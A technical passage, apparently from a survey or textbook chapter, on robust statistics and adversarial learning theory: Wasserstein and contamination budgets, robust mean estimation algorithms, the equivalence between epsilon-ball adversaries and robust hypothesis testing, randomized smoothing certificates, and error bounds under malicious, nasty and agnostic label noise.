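The first term comes from comparing a distribution that always gives 0 with one that has a share η of its mass spread evenly over a sphere of radius √(k/η) in k dimensions and the rest at 0. The second distribution has variance 1 in every direction, so the assumption permits both. An adversary who may replace a share η can turn one into the other, and their W1 distance is η · √(k/η) = √(ηk). The factor √k appears because the outliers can point in every direction. Their effects on the mean cancel, but each outlier still adds to W1. The second term comes from shifting every point by ρ in the same direction.

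Suppose η = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and d = 100, as when the laboratory measures 100 rods at a time. The table lists the two terms separately, without constants.

| Target | Clean data | Term from η | Term from ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Covariance at most 1 | √η = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Whole distribution | Covariance at most 1 | √(ηd) = 1 | 0.1 |
| Mean | Sub-Gaussian | η√log(1/η) = 0.021 | 0.1 |
| Whole distribution | Sub-Gaussian | η√(d log(1/η)) = 0.21 | 0.1 |

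Small moves cause nearly all the error in estimating the mean of sub-Gaussian data, while outliers cause nearly all the error in estimating a whole distribution with bounded covariance. The figures for whole distributions assume unlimited data, and in practice the sampling error would be much larger than them. The bound on sampling error contains a factor n^(−1/k) for k above 2, and when k = 100 this factor is still 0.87 with a million points.

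The algorithm of Nietert and colleagues achieves the error in the first two rows in polynomial time. Ordinary filtering looks for the one direction with the largest variance, while this algorithm finds all directions with excess variance and adds up the excess. It then tends to remove points that lie far out in those directions taken together, and repeats until the sum is small. It uses the sum because the small moves add at most ρ²/η to the variance over all directions combined. Limiting each direction separately would only give an error of √k · ρ.

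The constants in the published pseudocode are set for the proof, not for practical use. With the values above, the algorithm returns the data unchanged unless the total excess variance exceeds roughly 10 billion.

### A stronger adversary and a smaller error

Nietert and colleagues limit the length of the average move. Pittas and Pensia limit only its size along each direction, so the adversary must satisfy

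average of |v·(x̃ᵢ − xᵢ)| ≤ ρ for every direction v

where x̃ᵢ is the moved version of xᵢ. The difference is large in high dimensions. Suppose each of the 100 rods has its own gauge, and every gauge adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. Along any one direction the average move is about 0.08, but the full list of 100 readings moves by about 1. The weaker model needs a budget of ρ = 1 to include this noise, and the stronger one needs only 0.08. In general the two budgets can differ by a factor of √d. The sample mean still moves by at most ρ under the stronger adversary, because its shift lies along a single direction.

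Setting aside the points that moved furthest no longer works, because all of them moved about equally far. In any one direction the statistician could set aside the worst fraction η of the points, but those points may differ from one direction to another. Pittas and Pensia prove that one set works for all directions. They treat the problem as a game in which one player puts weights on the points and the other chooses a direction. By a minimax theorem, the outcome is the same if the second player goes first, so the first player can choose weights to suit that direction. To apply the theorem, they also have to allow blends of directions, which need a separate bound.

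Existing filtering algorithms, and others that rely on stability, therefore already work in the combined model. If the clean sample is stable with bound δ, as defined for filtering, they estimate the mean with error of order δ + ρ. For sub-Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, efficient algorithms can then achieve error η√log(1/η) + ρ, plus a sampling error of order √(d/n), as shown in the third row of the table. Nietert and colleagues had achieved only √η + ρ and suspected that no efficient algorithm could do better. At η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the error falls from 0.2 to about 0.12, ignoring constants.

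For k directions, Pittas and Pensia achieve δ√k + ρ in polynomial time, with the adversary's moves also measured over k directions. When k = d, this measure is again the full length of the moves, so for learning a whole distribution the improvement is a smaller η term, not tolerance of a stronger adversary. Their theorems require η to be below a small unspecified constant.

### Wasserstein filtering

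In *Wasserstein Filtering* (August 2026), Xu, Chen and Huang proposed a filter that uses W1 both to measure the error and to pick out suspicious points. Their adversary has only a contamination budget, so it replaces a share η of the points and leaves the rest unchanged. Among all subsets that keep a share 1 − η of the data, the filter selects the one whose distribution is furthest in W1 from the full sample.

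Selecting the subset furthest from the full sample works when outliers distort the sample. In a sample with nine points at 1, 2, …, 9 and one at 1,000, removing the outlier changes the distribution by 99.5 in W1, while removing any other point changes it by about 11.

Checking every subset would take too long, so Xu and colleagues give each point a weight and adjust the weights by gradient steps. One version, SinkWF, uses a smoothed W1 distance that requires the distances between all pairs of points. Another, SlicedWF, averages W1 over random one-dimensional projections, which uses less memory but is less accurate in high dimensions. A third removes one point at a time, so it misses clusters of outliers.

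For clean data with variance at most σ² in every direction, they prove an error of order σ√(dη) plus sampling error, and show that this is the best possible under their model. The conditions are restrictive, and one nearly assumes that the filter works, since it requires some subset without distant outliers to lie further from the full sample than every subset that contains one. In their own example, where the clean data are spread evenly through a cube, the distance to the outliers must grow in proportion to the sample size. The optimality result also restricts the dimension to the order of 1/η.

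The experiments score each method by the chance that it rates a random outlier as more suspicious than a random clean point, so guessing scores 0.5. In one test, 500 points form two concentric rings, and a tight cluster of outliers sits between the rings. With 15% outliers, SinkWF scored 0.99. A standard spectral filter scored 0.38, because it flags points at the edge of the data and these outliers were in the middle.

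The results were much closer on 14 benchmark data sets. SlicedWF averaged 0.77 and SinkWF 0.76, compared with 0.79 for Deep Isolation Forest, an existing method that scores points by how easily random splits isolate them. These averages do not support Xu and colleagues' claim of "consistent superiority". SinkWF did poorly on a set of 95,156 points with only 0.03% outliers, scoring 0.58 against 0.93 for Deep Isolation Forest. Removing about 30 points hardly changes the distribution, so W1 is little help in identifying which ones to remove.

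They also trained an image generator on 70,000 handwritten digits after masking part of some images. They scored it by the Fréchet Inception Distance between generated and clean images, where lower is better. When 15% of the images had a random quarter masked, filtering improved the score from 21.13 to 4.83. When 5% were masked, filtering worsened the score from 17.23 to 20.77, even though SlicedWF found the masked images almost perfectly. Training on the original clean digits gave 12.45. The scores of 4.83, 12.45 and 20.77 all come from clean or nearly clean training sets, which suggests that much of the variation is unrelated to contamination.

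### Can one distance cover both?

Moving every point slightly can produce a small total variation distance if the clean distribution is smooth. Shifting a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.04, since the two curves overlap almost completely. But rounding every Gaussian reading to the nearest 0.1 mm gives a distance of 1, even though no reading moves by more than 0.05 mm, because the Gaussian assigns probability zero to the set of rounded values.

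W1 can likewise cover outliers if the data have a limited range. Suppose a gauge only shows values from 0 to 20 millimetres. Moving a tenth of the readings from about 10 to the end of the scale uses a W1 budget of about 1. The error in the mean is then guaranteed to be at most 1 millimetre, whereas treating the same attack as contamination with η = 0.1 gives a guarantee of about 0.25 for Gaussian data.

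The Prokhorov distance, which Hampel used to define qualitative robustness, allows both kinds of change but limits them with the same number. At a distance of 0.01, for example, up to 1% of the points can move anywhere, and the rest can each move by up to 0.01 units. Switching from millimetres to metres therefore changes the share of outliers that corresponds to a given amount of drift.

Nietert and colleagues instead use the smallest W1 distance that remains after replacing a share η of one distribution. This keeps the budgets separate, but the result is not a true distance because it satisfies the triangle inequality only approximately. Suppose η = 0.1 and an adversary moves one of ten points far away. The remaining distance between the original sample and this second sample is 0, because the moved point can be replaced. If the adversary then moves another point far away, the remaining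 distance between the second and third samples is also 0. But the first and third samples differ in two points, and replacing one of them still leaves a large distance.

With two budgets, the statistician may need to know both η and ρ, and ρ is hard to measure. The algorithm of Nietert and colleagues takes both as inputs. Pittas and Pensia reply that people often don't know which kind of corruption their data contain, and that a stability-based algorithm works for outliers, small moves or both after a change to one parameter. Some versions don't need that parameter either. Xu and colleagues estimate η from the largest gap between the sorted weights and report little loss from doing so, but their model has no ρ.

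These replies concern running an algorithm. To say how large its error might be, the laboratory still needs a value for ρ. It cannot get one from the data, because a drift of 0.1 millimetres in every reading looks exactly like a rod that is 0.1 millimetres longer. It would have to find ρ another way, for example by measuring a rod whose length it already knows.

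## Whether epsilon-ball robustness is a form of robust hypothesis testing

A classifier with two classes does the same job as a test between two distributions, deciding whether an input came from p, the distribution of one class, or q, the distribution of the other. In Huber's theory of testing, the adversary replaces p and q with distributions from their contamination sets. In work on neural networks, the adversary instead moves each input by up to ε. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that the two attacks do exactly the same damage if the contamination sets are the W∞ balls of radius ε around p and q.

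### Moving inputs and moving distributions

Suppose the two classes are equally common, and the classifier answers q on some region A and p on the remaining inputs, B. Write A^ε for the set of all points within ε of A. The adversary can make the classifier fail on an input from p exactly when that input lies in A^ε, so the adversarial risk is

½p(A^ε) + ½q(B^ε)

An adversary who replaces p with P and q with Q causes an error of ½P(A) + ½Q(B). By the theorem, the adversarial risk equals the largest such error over all P and Q within W∞ distance ε of p and q, respectively. This holds for every classifier, not only the best one.

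In the tampered gauge example, the corrupted-instance risk was 0.15. We can get the same figure by changing the distribution, if we shift the long rods' readings between 10.6 and 10.65 down by 0.05. The new distribution is within W∞ distance 0.05 of the old one, and long rods with readings below the threshold of 10.6 again make up 15% of the total.

One half of the proof uses a coupling. If P is within W∞ distance ε of p, one can draw X from p and X′ from P jointly so that they are never more than ε apart. Whenever X′ lands in A, X lies in A^ε, so P(A) ≤ p(A^ε). The same argument gives Q(B) ≤ q(B^ε). Replacing the distributions therefore causes no more error than moving the inputs.

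The other half needs a distribution P that reaches this limit. We can construct one by moving every input in A^ε to some point of A at most ε away and leaving the other inputs where they are. This requires infinitely many choices, and the moved inputs have no well-defined distribution unless the chosen point is a measurable function of the input. Pydi and Jog use a measurable selection theorem, which guarantees that suitable choices exist.

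Even p(A^ε) can be undefined in standard probability theory. Pydi and Jog construct a three-dimensional region that has a well-defined probability but whose expansion does not, and they fix the definition by enlarging the class of events that have probabilities. They report that neglecting such details has led to incorrect proofs in some earlier theoretical work.

The theorem also bears on whether seeing the data helps an adversary. An epsilon-ball adversary sees the input before moving it, while one who replaces p with P chooses P before seeing the input. For a single input the two are equally strong, because the second adversary can decide in advance where it would move each possible input.

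The theorem does not hold for W1. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, showed that a W1 adversary with the same budget is at least as strong as an epsilon-ball adversary and sometimes stronger. Suppose inputs from p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, inputs from q are always 0, and the budget is 0.25. A W1 adversary can halve every input from p and spread the inputs from q evenly between 0 and 0.5. Each change moves the inputs by 0.25 on average, and the classes then look identical, so the risk is 0.5. Against an epsilon-ball adversary, a classifier that answers q up to 0.25 fails only on inputs from p up to 0.5, and its risk is 0.25. (The paper uses the same two classes with a budget of 0.75, but at that budget its own formula gives a risk of 0.5 for the epsilon-ball adversary too.)

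### Where Huber and Strassen's condition comes in

The W∞ sets also satisfy Huber and Strassen's condition for a least favourable pair. The ceiling on an event A is v(A) = p(A^ε) for the set around p, so the condition to check is

v(A or C) + v(A and C) ≤ v(A) + v(C)

for all events A and C. A point is within ε of "A or C" exactly when it is within ε of at least one of the two, so v(A or C) is the probability under p of "A^ε or C^ε". A point within ε of "A and C" is within ε of both, so v(A and C) is at most the probability of "A^ε and C^ε". For an ordinary distribution such as p, these two probabilities add up to exactly p(A^ε) + p(C^ε), which is the right side.

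The right side is larger when an input lies between the regions. With ε = 0.5, for example, the adversary can move an input at 1.2 into the interval from 0 to 1 or the interval from 1.5 to 2, but not into both at once.

Pydi and Jog use this property to show that the game between classifier and adversary has an equilibrium in ordinary Euclidean space. The equilibrium consists of a best region A and a hardest pair of distributions, and neither player gains by moving second or by randomising. Rafael Pinot and colleagues had earlier proved that no equilibrium exists when the adversary is penalised for moving inputs instead of being held to a fixed limit.

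### The best achievable risk

With equal class probabilities, the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can achieve is

R* = ½(1 − D)

D = inf over couplings of p and q of the probability that |X − Y| > 2ε

Here X is an input from p and Y is an input from q. The coupling pairs inputs from the two classes, and a pair scores 1 if its inputs are more than 2ε apart and 0 otherwise. D is the lowest average score over all couplings, so finding it is an optimal-transport problem. At ε = 0, a pair scores 0 only if its inputs are identical, so D is the total variation distance and R* is the ordinary error of the best classifier.

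The cost changes at 2ε because both inputs can move. If two inputs from different classes are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to the point halfway between them. Any classifier gives a single answer there, so it gets one of the two wrong. In the best pairing, a share 1 − D of the pairs are at most 2ε apart, and the classifier must get half of the inputs in those pairs wrong.

No classifier can therefore do better than ½(1 − D). To show that a classifier can reach this bound, Pydi and Jog use a theorem of Volker Strassen, which implies that D also equals the largest possible value of q(S) − p(S^(2ε)) over all regions S. For a region S that reaches this value, the classifier answers q everywhere within ε of S and p elsewhere. It then remains correct under any perturbation of up to ε on every input from q that lies in S, and on every input from p that is more than 2ε from S. Its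 risk is at most ½(1 − q(S) + p(S^(2ε))), which equals ½(1 − D).

For a finite set of inputs, the formula amounts to a matching problem. Let one class have inputs at 0, 1 and 2, and the other at 2.5, 4 and 6. With ε = 0.5, only 2 and 2.5 are close enough to pair, so any classifier must fail on at least one of the six inputs. With ε = 1, 1 can be paired with 2.5 and 2 with 4, so any classifier must fail on at least two. A threshold at 3.5 reaches this minimum, failing only on 2.5 and 4.

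The risk can be zero only if inputs from different classes are always at least 2ε apart. Pydi and Jog evaluated the formula on CIFAR-10, the handwritten digits of MNIST and two other image data sets. They found values above zero, so at the radii that gave these values, even a classifier that had memorised the training set could not be perfectly robust on it.

Pydi and Jog later extended the formula to unequal classes. Suppose 900 messages are ordinary and 100 are spam. The adversary can pair each spam message with a different ordinary message, and it forces one error for every close pair. It can therefore force at most 100 errors in 1,000 messages, which is the number a filter makes if it labels every message ordinary.

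### Two Gaussians and two adversaries

Let p and q be Gaussians with variance 1 and means −1 and 1, respectively. Without an adversary, the best classifier uses a threshold at 0. It misclassifies an input from p that is more than one standard deviation above p's mean, or an input from q that is more than one standard deviation below q's mean, so its error is Φ(−1) = 0.159.

An adversary with ε = 0.5 can shift every input from p up by 0.5 and every input from q down by 0.5. The classes become N(−0.5, 1) and N(0.5, 1), and the lowest possible error rises to Φ(−0.5) = 0.309. The threshold at 0 achieves this error, because it now misclassifies inputs from p that were above −0.5 before the shift.

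The transport formula gives the same risk. Shifting the curve of q down by 1 gives N(0, 1), which overlaps p in an area of 2Φ(−0.5) = 0.617. So 61.7% of the inputs from p can be paired with an input from q exactly 1 away, which is within the limit of 2ε = 1. Pairing each x from p with x + 2 from q would be worse, because every pair would be 2 apart. With the better pairing, D is 0.383 and the risk is ½(1 − 0.383) = 0.309.

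Now let the adversary use TV contamination with η = 0.1. It can replace a tenth of each class with inputs on the wrong side of the threshold, which raises each class's error by 0.1, to 0.259. No classifier can do better, because the clean classes are 0.683 apart in total variation and the adversary can reduce that distance by 0.2, so the lowest achievable error is ½(1 − 0.483) = 0.259.

The hardest pairs differ because the TV budget limits how much mass can move, while the epsilon-ball budget limits how far it can move. In this example, Huber's formulas put the thresholds at −0.64 and 0.64. The TV adversary moves a tenth of p's mass from below −0.64 to above 0.64, and does the reverse to q. All of this mass moves at least 1.28, which is farther than the epsilon-ball adversary can move it. The epsilon-ball adversary instead moves all the mass by 0.5, which would require a TV budget of 0.197,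 about twice what the TV adversary has.

Which adversary does more harm depends on how far apart the classes are:

| Class means | No adversary | ε = 0.5 | TV, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.259 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.023 | 0.067 | 0.123 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.101 |

When the classes are far apart, few inputs lie near the boundary, so small perturbations have little effect. A total variation (TV) adversary that can change a tenth of the inputs can still move them across the gap, however wide it is.

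The hardest pairs also lead to different tests when there are several readings. For the TV pair, Huber's clipped test limits each reading's log-likelihood ratio to between −1.28 and 1.28. For the epsilon-ball pair, the log-likelihood ratio is −x, with no limit. A reading of −50 was between −50.5 and −49.5 before it was perturbed, so it is still overwhelming evidence for p.

For a single reading from these Gaussians, both tests use the same threshold at 0. Clipping never changes the decision on a single observation when the classes are equally likely, because it does not move a likelihood ratio from one side of 1 to the other. An epsilon-ball adversary can change which boundary is best. Suppose both classes have mean 0 but their standard deviations are 2 and 1. Without an adversary, the best classifier assigns readings beyond ±1.36 to the wider class and has an error of 0.34. At ε = 0.5, that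 classifier has an adversarial risk of 0.52, which is worse than always giving the same answer. The best boundary at this ε, calculated from the solution that Pydi and Jog derive for this case, is at ±2.35, with a risk of 0.46.

### Randomized smoothing

These calculations require known class distributions, which nobody has for photographs. Testing theory can still help with a single photograph if the defender adds noise from a known distribution. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed this idea in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input x, runs an ordinary network on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer.

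Suppose the network answers "cat" on a noisy copy of x with probability a, where a is above 1/2. An adversary then moves x by δ, so the noisy copies follow a Gaussian centred at x + δ instead of x. The network may be arbitrarily complicated, so we assume only that the region where it answers "cat" has probability a under the original Gaussian. We want to find how small that region's probability can be under the shifted Gaussian.

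The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which says that likelihood ratio tests are the best tests between two known distributions, answers this. Think of "cat" as the decision that the noise was centred at x. The region with probability a under the original Gaussian and the least probability under the shifted one contains the points z where the likelihood ratio most favours x. The logarithm of that ratio is

(‖δ‖² − 2δ·(z − x)) / (2σ²)

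It depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. By the earlier formula for linear classifiers, this boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(a) from x. After the shift, the centre of the noise is at most ‖δ‖ closer to the boundary, and the probability of "cat" is still at least

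Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This exceeds 1/2, so that "cat" remains the most common answer, as long as

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(a)

With σ = 0.5 and a = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the adversary moves the image by 0.3, at least 75% of the noisy copies are still classified as "cat".

The certificate is exact for a linear network, so no argument that uses only a and σ can give a larger radius. The argument here uses the lemma, which usually identifies the best test, to find the worst network. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the network inside it may still fail on a much smaller change.

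The defender has to estimate a by sampling. Even if the classifier labels all of 100,000 noisy copies "cat", the defender can be 99.9% confident only that a is above 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 1.9 at σ = 0.5. More noise raises the radius for a given a but also makes the images harder to recognise. If doubling σ to 1 lowers a from 0.9 to 0.7, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.52.

Later work mostly improved the network inside the smoothed classifier. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman and colleagues, 2019) trained this network on attacks against the smoothed classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose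 from 49% in Cohen and colleagues' work to 71% in Carlini and colleagues'.

The certificate is much weaker for the ℓ∞ norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 3/255, well short of the usual 8/255. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang et al., 2020) derives certificates for other kinds of noise and other norms. It also proves that if a method uses only how often the classifier gives each answer under noise, the ℓ∞ radius it can usefully certify must shrink as the number of dimensions grows.

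### Where the equivalence stops

Pydi and Jog prove the W∞ equivalence only for corrupted-instance risk. When the adversary replaces q with Q, every draw from Q still counts as a member of q's class, regardless of its location. Error-region risk instead uses the altered input's own label, so a test between p and q does not describe it. The equivalence extends to more than two classes and to other losses, but Pydi and Jog leave open whether the transport formula and the equilibrium also extend.

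The formula also assumes that p and q are known, and replacing them with samples is not straightforward. For Gaussian classes, the W∞ distance between a finite sample and the distribution it came from is infinite, because the distribution puts some probability arbitrarily far from every sample point. A W∞ set around the sample therefore never contains the true distribution, however large ε is.

*Reverse Euclidean and Gaussian isoperimetric inequalities for parallel sets with applications* (Jog, 2020) bounds the number of samples needed to estimate the best achievable risk when both class distributions are smoothed with Gaussian noise. The proof uses a limit on how irregular a region's boundary can be after the region is expanded by ε. The constant in that limit grows exponentially with the dimension, although Jog does not claim that it must. Estimating the best achievable risk also does not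 produce a classifier that achieves it.

The largest difference from Huber's problem is the number of observations. A statistician who tests p against q usually has many draws from the same distribution, but a classifier must label each input separately. In the Gaussian example, suppose the laboratory had 16 independent readings of the same object, and an adversary could move each one by up to 0.5. Their average would have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the error would fall from 0.309 with one reading to Φ(−2) = 0.023.

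More training data can help a classifier find the right threshold, but cannot reduce the error below 0.309. Of that error, 0.159 would remain without any adversary, whereas in estimation the whole error floor comes from corruption. Taking several photographs of the same object would supply more observations, but would not help if the adversary had altered the object itself, since every photograph would contain the same change.

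### One theory or two subjects

The argument for a single theory is that both problems are the same game. Somebody chooses a decision region, an adversary chooses distributions near p and q, and Huber and Strassen's theorem gives the pair that is hardest to tell apart. The problems differ only in the upper bound on the probability of an event A. If the adversary can both move samples by up to ε and replace a fraction η of them, the bound is p(A^ε) + η, capped at 1. For the Gaussians with means −1 and 1, ε = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the best error is then 0.409, which is 0.309 plus 0.1. Huber and Strassen had already covered such a combination in 1973, since the Prokhorov distance allows both changes. On this view, work on adversarial examples rediscovered part of a neighbourhood that statisticians had been using for forty years.

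Epsilon-ball robustness and robust hypothesis testing can be treated as separate subjects because the theory they share solves Huber's problem but not most of the neural network problem. When p and q are known, Huber's theory gives a test that can be computed from two thresholds, and it shows how the error falls as observations accumulate. For photographs, the theorem guarantees that a best region exists, but researchers still have to find a good one from examples in thousands of dimensions. Adversarial training does this without calculating a hardest pair, and randomized smoothing uses testing theory without requiring the class distributions to be known.

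The two definitions are exactly equivalent, so a theorem about one kind of risk also holds for the other whenever its assumptions are met. The equivalence is less useful as a source of methods. Pydi and Jog suggest that identifying the hardest distributions could lead to new robust algorithms, but training an ordinary classifier on them is not always enough. In the Gaussian example, their midpoint construction gives another hardest pair for ε = 0.5, in which the two classes have identical densities between −0.5 and 0.5. Thresholds at 0 and 0.4 both have an error of 0.309 on that pair, but the threshold at 0.4 has a risk of 0.322 on the original classes when an adversary can move each input.

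## Corrupting the training data or the input to be classified

An adversary can make a classifier fail by corrupting its training data (poisoning) or by altering the inputs it later classifies (evasion). A classifier that withstands both attacks would be easier to build if protection against one also protected against the other. We can compare the two attacks by the share of inputs that the trained classifier gets wrong under each.

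A classifier can tolerate small shifts in both its training data and its inputs, yet fail because of a single false training example. Suppose the laboratory learns to sort rods from labelled examples, where short rods measure 10 to 10.4 millimetres and long ones 10.6 to 11. It puts its threshold halfway between the longest short example and the shortest long one, which is close to 10.5 if there are plenty of clean examples. If an adversary shifts every example by up to 0.05, the threshold moves by at most 0.05 and stays at least 0.05 from every clean rod, so the laboratory can also tolerate shifts of up to 0.05 in the rods it sorts later. But if the adversary adds a single example of 1,000 millimetres labelled "short", the threshold jumps to about 505, and the laboratory calls every rod short.

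### Malicious, nasty and agnostic noise

Learning theory usually assumes that a target rule c labels inputs drawn from a clean distribution, and that the learner knows only that c belongs to some class of rules. The learner's error is the probability that its classifier disagrees with c on a new, unaltered input. Three models describe how an adversary may corrupt the training examples:

- In malicious noise, each example is clean with probability 1 − η. Otherwise the adversary supplies any input with any label.
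- In nasty noise, which is another name for strong contamination, the adversary replaces a share of about η of the examples with anything.
- In agnostic noise, the adversary leaves the inputs alone but commits in advance to a corrupted labelling, which differs from c with probability at most η.

Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise, which resembles Huber contamination, in 1985. Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise in 2002.

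Empirical risk minimisation, the standard learning method, picks the rule in the class that disagrees with the fewest training labels. Under nasty noise, the target disagrees with at most a share η of the labels, so the chosen rule does too. The chosen rule can therefore differ from the target on up to 2η of the examples, counting both those where it disagrees with the label and those the adversary replaced. Under malicious noise, the chosen rule's mistakes make up at most a share η of the data, and the clean examples make up 1 − η, so its error on clean inputs is at most η/(1 − η). With enough data, both bounds carry over to new inputs.

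If a classifier must always give the same answer to the same input, no method can guarantee an error rate below 2η, where η is the fraction of training examples the adversary can corrupt. Suppose a factory sorts parts into good and faulty by model number, and model A makes up 20% of all parts. Two possible rules differ only in whether model A is good or faulty. With η = 0.1, the adversary can flip the labels of half the model A examples. The training data then look the same whichever rule is right, so whatever answer the classifier gives for model A, it will be wrong on 20% of all parts if the other rule is right.

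This argument works for nasty and agnostic noise. A malicious adversary cannot change existing examples, so it must add one false example for each clean example of model A. If model A makes up a share m of clean parts, this requires (1 − η)m = η, so m = η/(1 − η), or about 0.111 when η = 0.1. The two limits, 2η and η/(1 − η), are also the distances at which two distributions become impossible to tell apart under TV and Huber contamination, respectively.

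### Classifiers that answer at random

In estimation, the best answer lay halfway between two indistinguishable truths, so the error floor was half the distance between them. A classifier cannot answer halfway between good and faulty, but it can toss a coin for every part of model A, which makes it wrong on half of these parts whichever rule is correct. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) worked out how much such randomness helps in general.

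| Noise | Best error with fixed answers | Best error with random answers | Values at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | η/(2(1 − η)) | 0.111 and 0.056 |
| Nasty, input distribution unknown | 2η | 1.5η | 0.20 and 0.15 |
| Nasty, input distribution known | 2η | η | 0.20 and 0.10 |
| Agnostic | 2η | η | 0.20 and 0.10 |

Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that no learner can beat the value for malicious noise, but with a reasonable amount of data they could reduce the error only to 6/7 of η/(1 − η). Blanc gets within γ of the optimum using on the order of d/γ² examples, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way.

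The algorithm for malicious noise keeps a weighted vote among the rules in the class. It can't just toss a coin wherever the labels conflict, because most inputs appear only once in the data. If the vote is tied, the algorithm tosses a coin. Otherwise, it gives the majority answer with a probability higher than that answer's share of the vote, so if 75% of the vote is for "good", it answers "good" with probability at least 83%. In each round, the algorithm looks for the rule that, if it were the target, would put the current vote's error furthest above the permitted level, and gives that rule more weight. It stops after about 1/γ rounds, when no rule would put the error above that level.

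The extra η/2 under nasty noise arises because the learner doesn't know how common each input is. Suppose model A makes up 20% of the examples, half of them labelled "good" and half "faulty". The other 80% are spread thinly over thousands of models, all labelled "good". This sample could have come from clean data in which A and some other model, B, each made up 10% of the parts and B was faulty. In that case, the adversary turned nearly all the Bs into wrongly labelled As and relabelled the remaining Bs as good.

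The learner cannot identify which of the thousands of models is B, and labelling many of them faulty would add more errors on good models than it would prevent on B. It therefore misclassifies half of the As (5% of all parts) and nearly all the Bs (10%), for a total error of 15%. If the learner is given the frequency of each model, it can detect that the Bs are missing. It can learn these frequencies from clean unlabelled inputs, but Blanc leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can then achieve an error of η.

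The lower bounds for fixed answers rely on single inputs that make up a large share of the data. If every input is rare, the learner can toss a coin for each one in advance and keep the result. The average error across many inputs is about the same as with fresh tosses, so a classifier with fixed answers can also reach the lower error values. Photographs seldom repeat exactly, so the factor of two may matter little for image classifiers.

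### Clean labels and observed labels

All of these errors are measured against the clean target. Many papers on agnostic noise instead measure error against the corrupted labels, in which case empirical risk minimisation already achieves the best possible error, about η.

The two measures differ on model A. Half of its examples carry each label, so always answering "good", always answering "faulty" and tossing a coin each disagree with half of model A's observed labels, an error of 10% over all the data. Against the clean target, one of the fixed answers has an error of 0, the other 20% and the coin toss 10%. If the factory tests these three classifiers on held-out corrupted data, they will all get the same score, although one of them may be perfect and another wrong on every model A part.

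### Learning a robust classifier from clean data

Now let the training data be clean, and let the adversary alter the inputs afterwards. The earlier formula for the best achievable adversarial risk assumed that the distributions of the two classes, p and q, are known. A learner has only samples from them. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, define a learning task as a family of possible pairs (p, q). The learner receives n clean draws from each distribution and returns a classifier h. This classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if, for each class separately,

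P(some point within ε of the input gets the wrong answer from h) ≤ δ

An answer is wrong if it differs from the original input's class, so this is corrupted-instance risk. The task is robustly learnable with n samples if, for every pair in the family, the learner returns an (ε, δ)-robust classifier with probability at least 2/3.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that if a robust classifier exists, finding one does not take much data. Suppose a list of N classifiers contains an (ε, δ)-robust one for every pair in the family. The learner counts, for each classifier on the list, how many training inputs have an error within distance ε, and picks the classifier whose worse class has the smallest share. To bring the risk down to δ + δ′, it needs on the order of

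(δ + δ′)/δ′² · ln N

samples. With 2^10,000 candidates and δ = δ′ = 0.05, this is about 280,000, ignoring constants. For infinite families, they use a finite list in which every pair has a neighbour. Two pairs count as neighbours if one can turn one into the other by moving a small share of the mass anywhere and all of it by a small distance, so this definition combines the TV and W∞ budgets.

Robust learning can still take many more samples than ordinary learning. Bubeck and colleagues credit Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues (2018) with an example that uses two Gaussian classes. For instance, suppose each input consists of 10,000 numbers. Each number averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. Which class has the +1 varies from number to number, in a pattern the learner doesn't know.

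A single labelled example is enough for ordinary classification. The learner multiplies each number in a new input by the corresponding number in the example and adds up the products. The sum is about 10,000, give or take 2,550, if both belong to the same class, and about −10,000 if they don't, so the learner can classify by the sign of the sum with fewer than one error in a thousand.

But an adversary who can change each number by 0.5 can shift this sum by about 20,000, which reverses almost every answer. The shift is so large because it is proportional to the total size of the weights, and the weights taken from one example are mostly noise. If the learner averages ten examples, the adversary can shift the sum by only about 7,500, and the risk falls to about 0.4%.

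In d dimensions, one example is enough for ordinary classification if the variance of the noise is below the order of √d. For robust classification, this way of averaging needs a number of examples proportional to that variance, so it may need on the order of √d, which is about 55 for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method can improve on this order in their model. Bubeck and colleagues note that their own theorem gives an upper bound of order d on the number of examples, because the model involves only 2^d possible pairs.

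Their main result is that computing time can be a bigger obstacle than data. They construct a task that can be learned efficiently with a linear classifier, and that a learner with unlimited time can learn robustly from a moderate sample. But any statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the dimension d to learn it robustly, even for small perturbations. The construction generalises the one behind the 2016 lower bounds for robust estimation of Gaussians. It hides two well-separated distributions in a few directions of data that otherwise looks like an ordinary Gaussian. The same kind of hidden structure makes it hard to learn from corrupted data, and also hard to use clean data to learn a classifier that resists corrupted inputs.

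### One flipped bit

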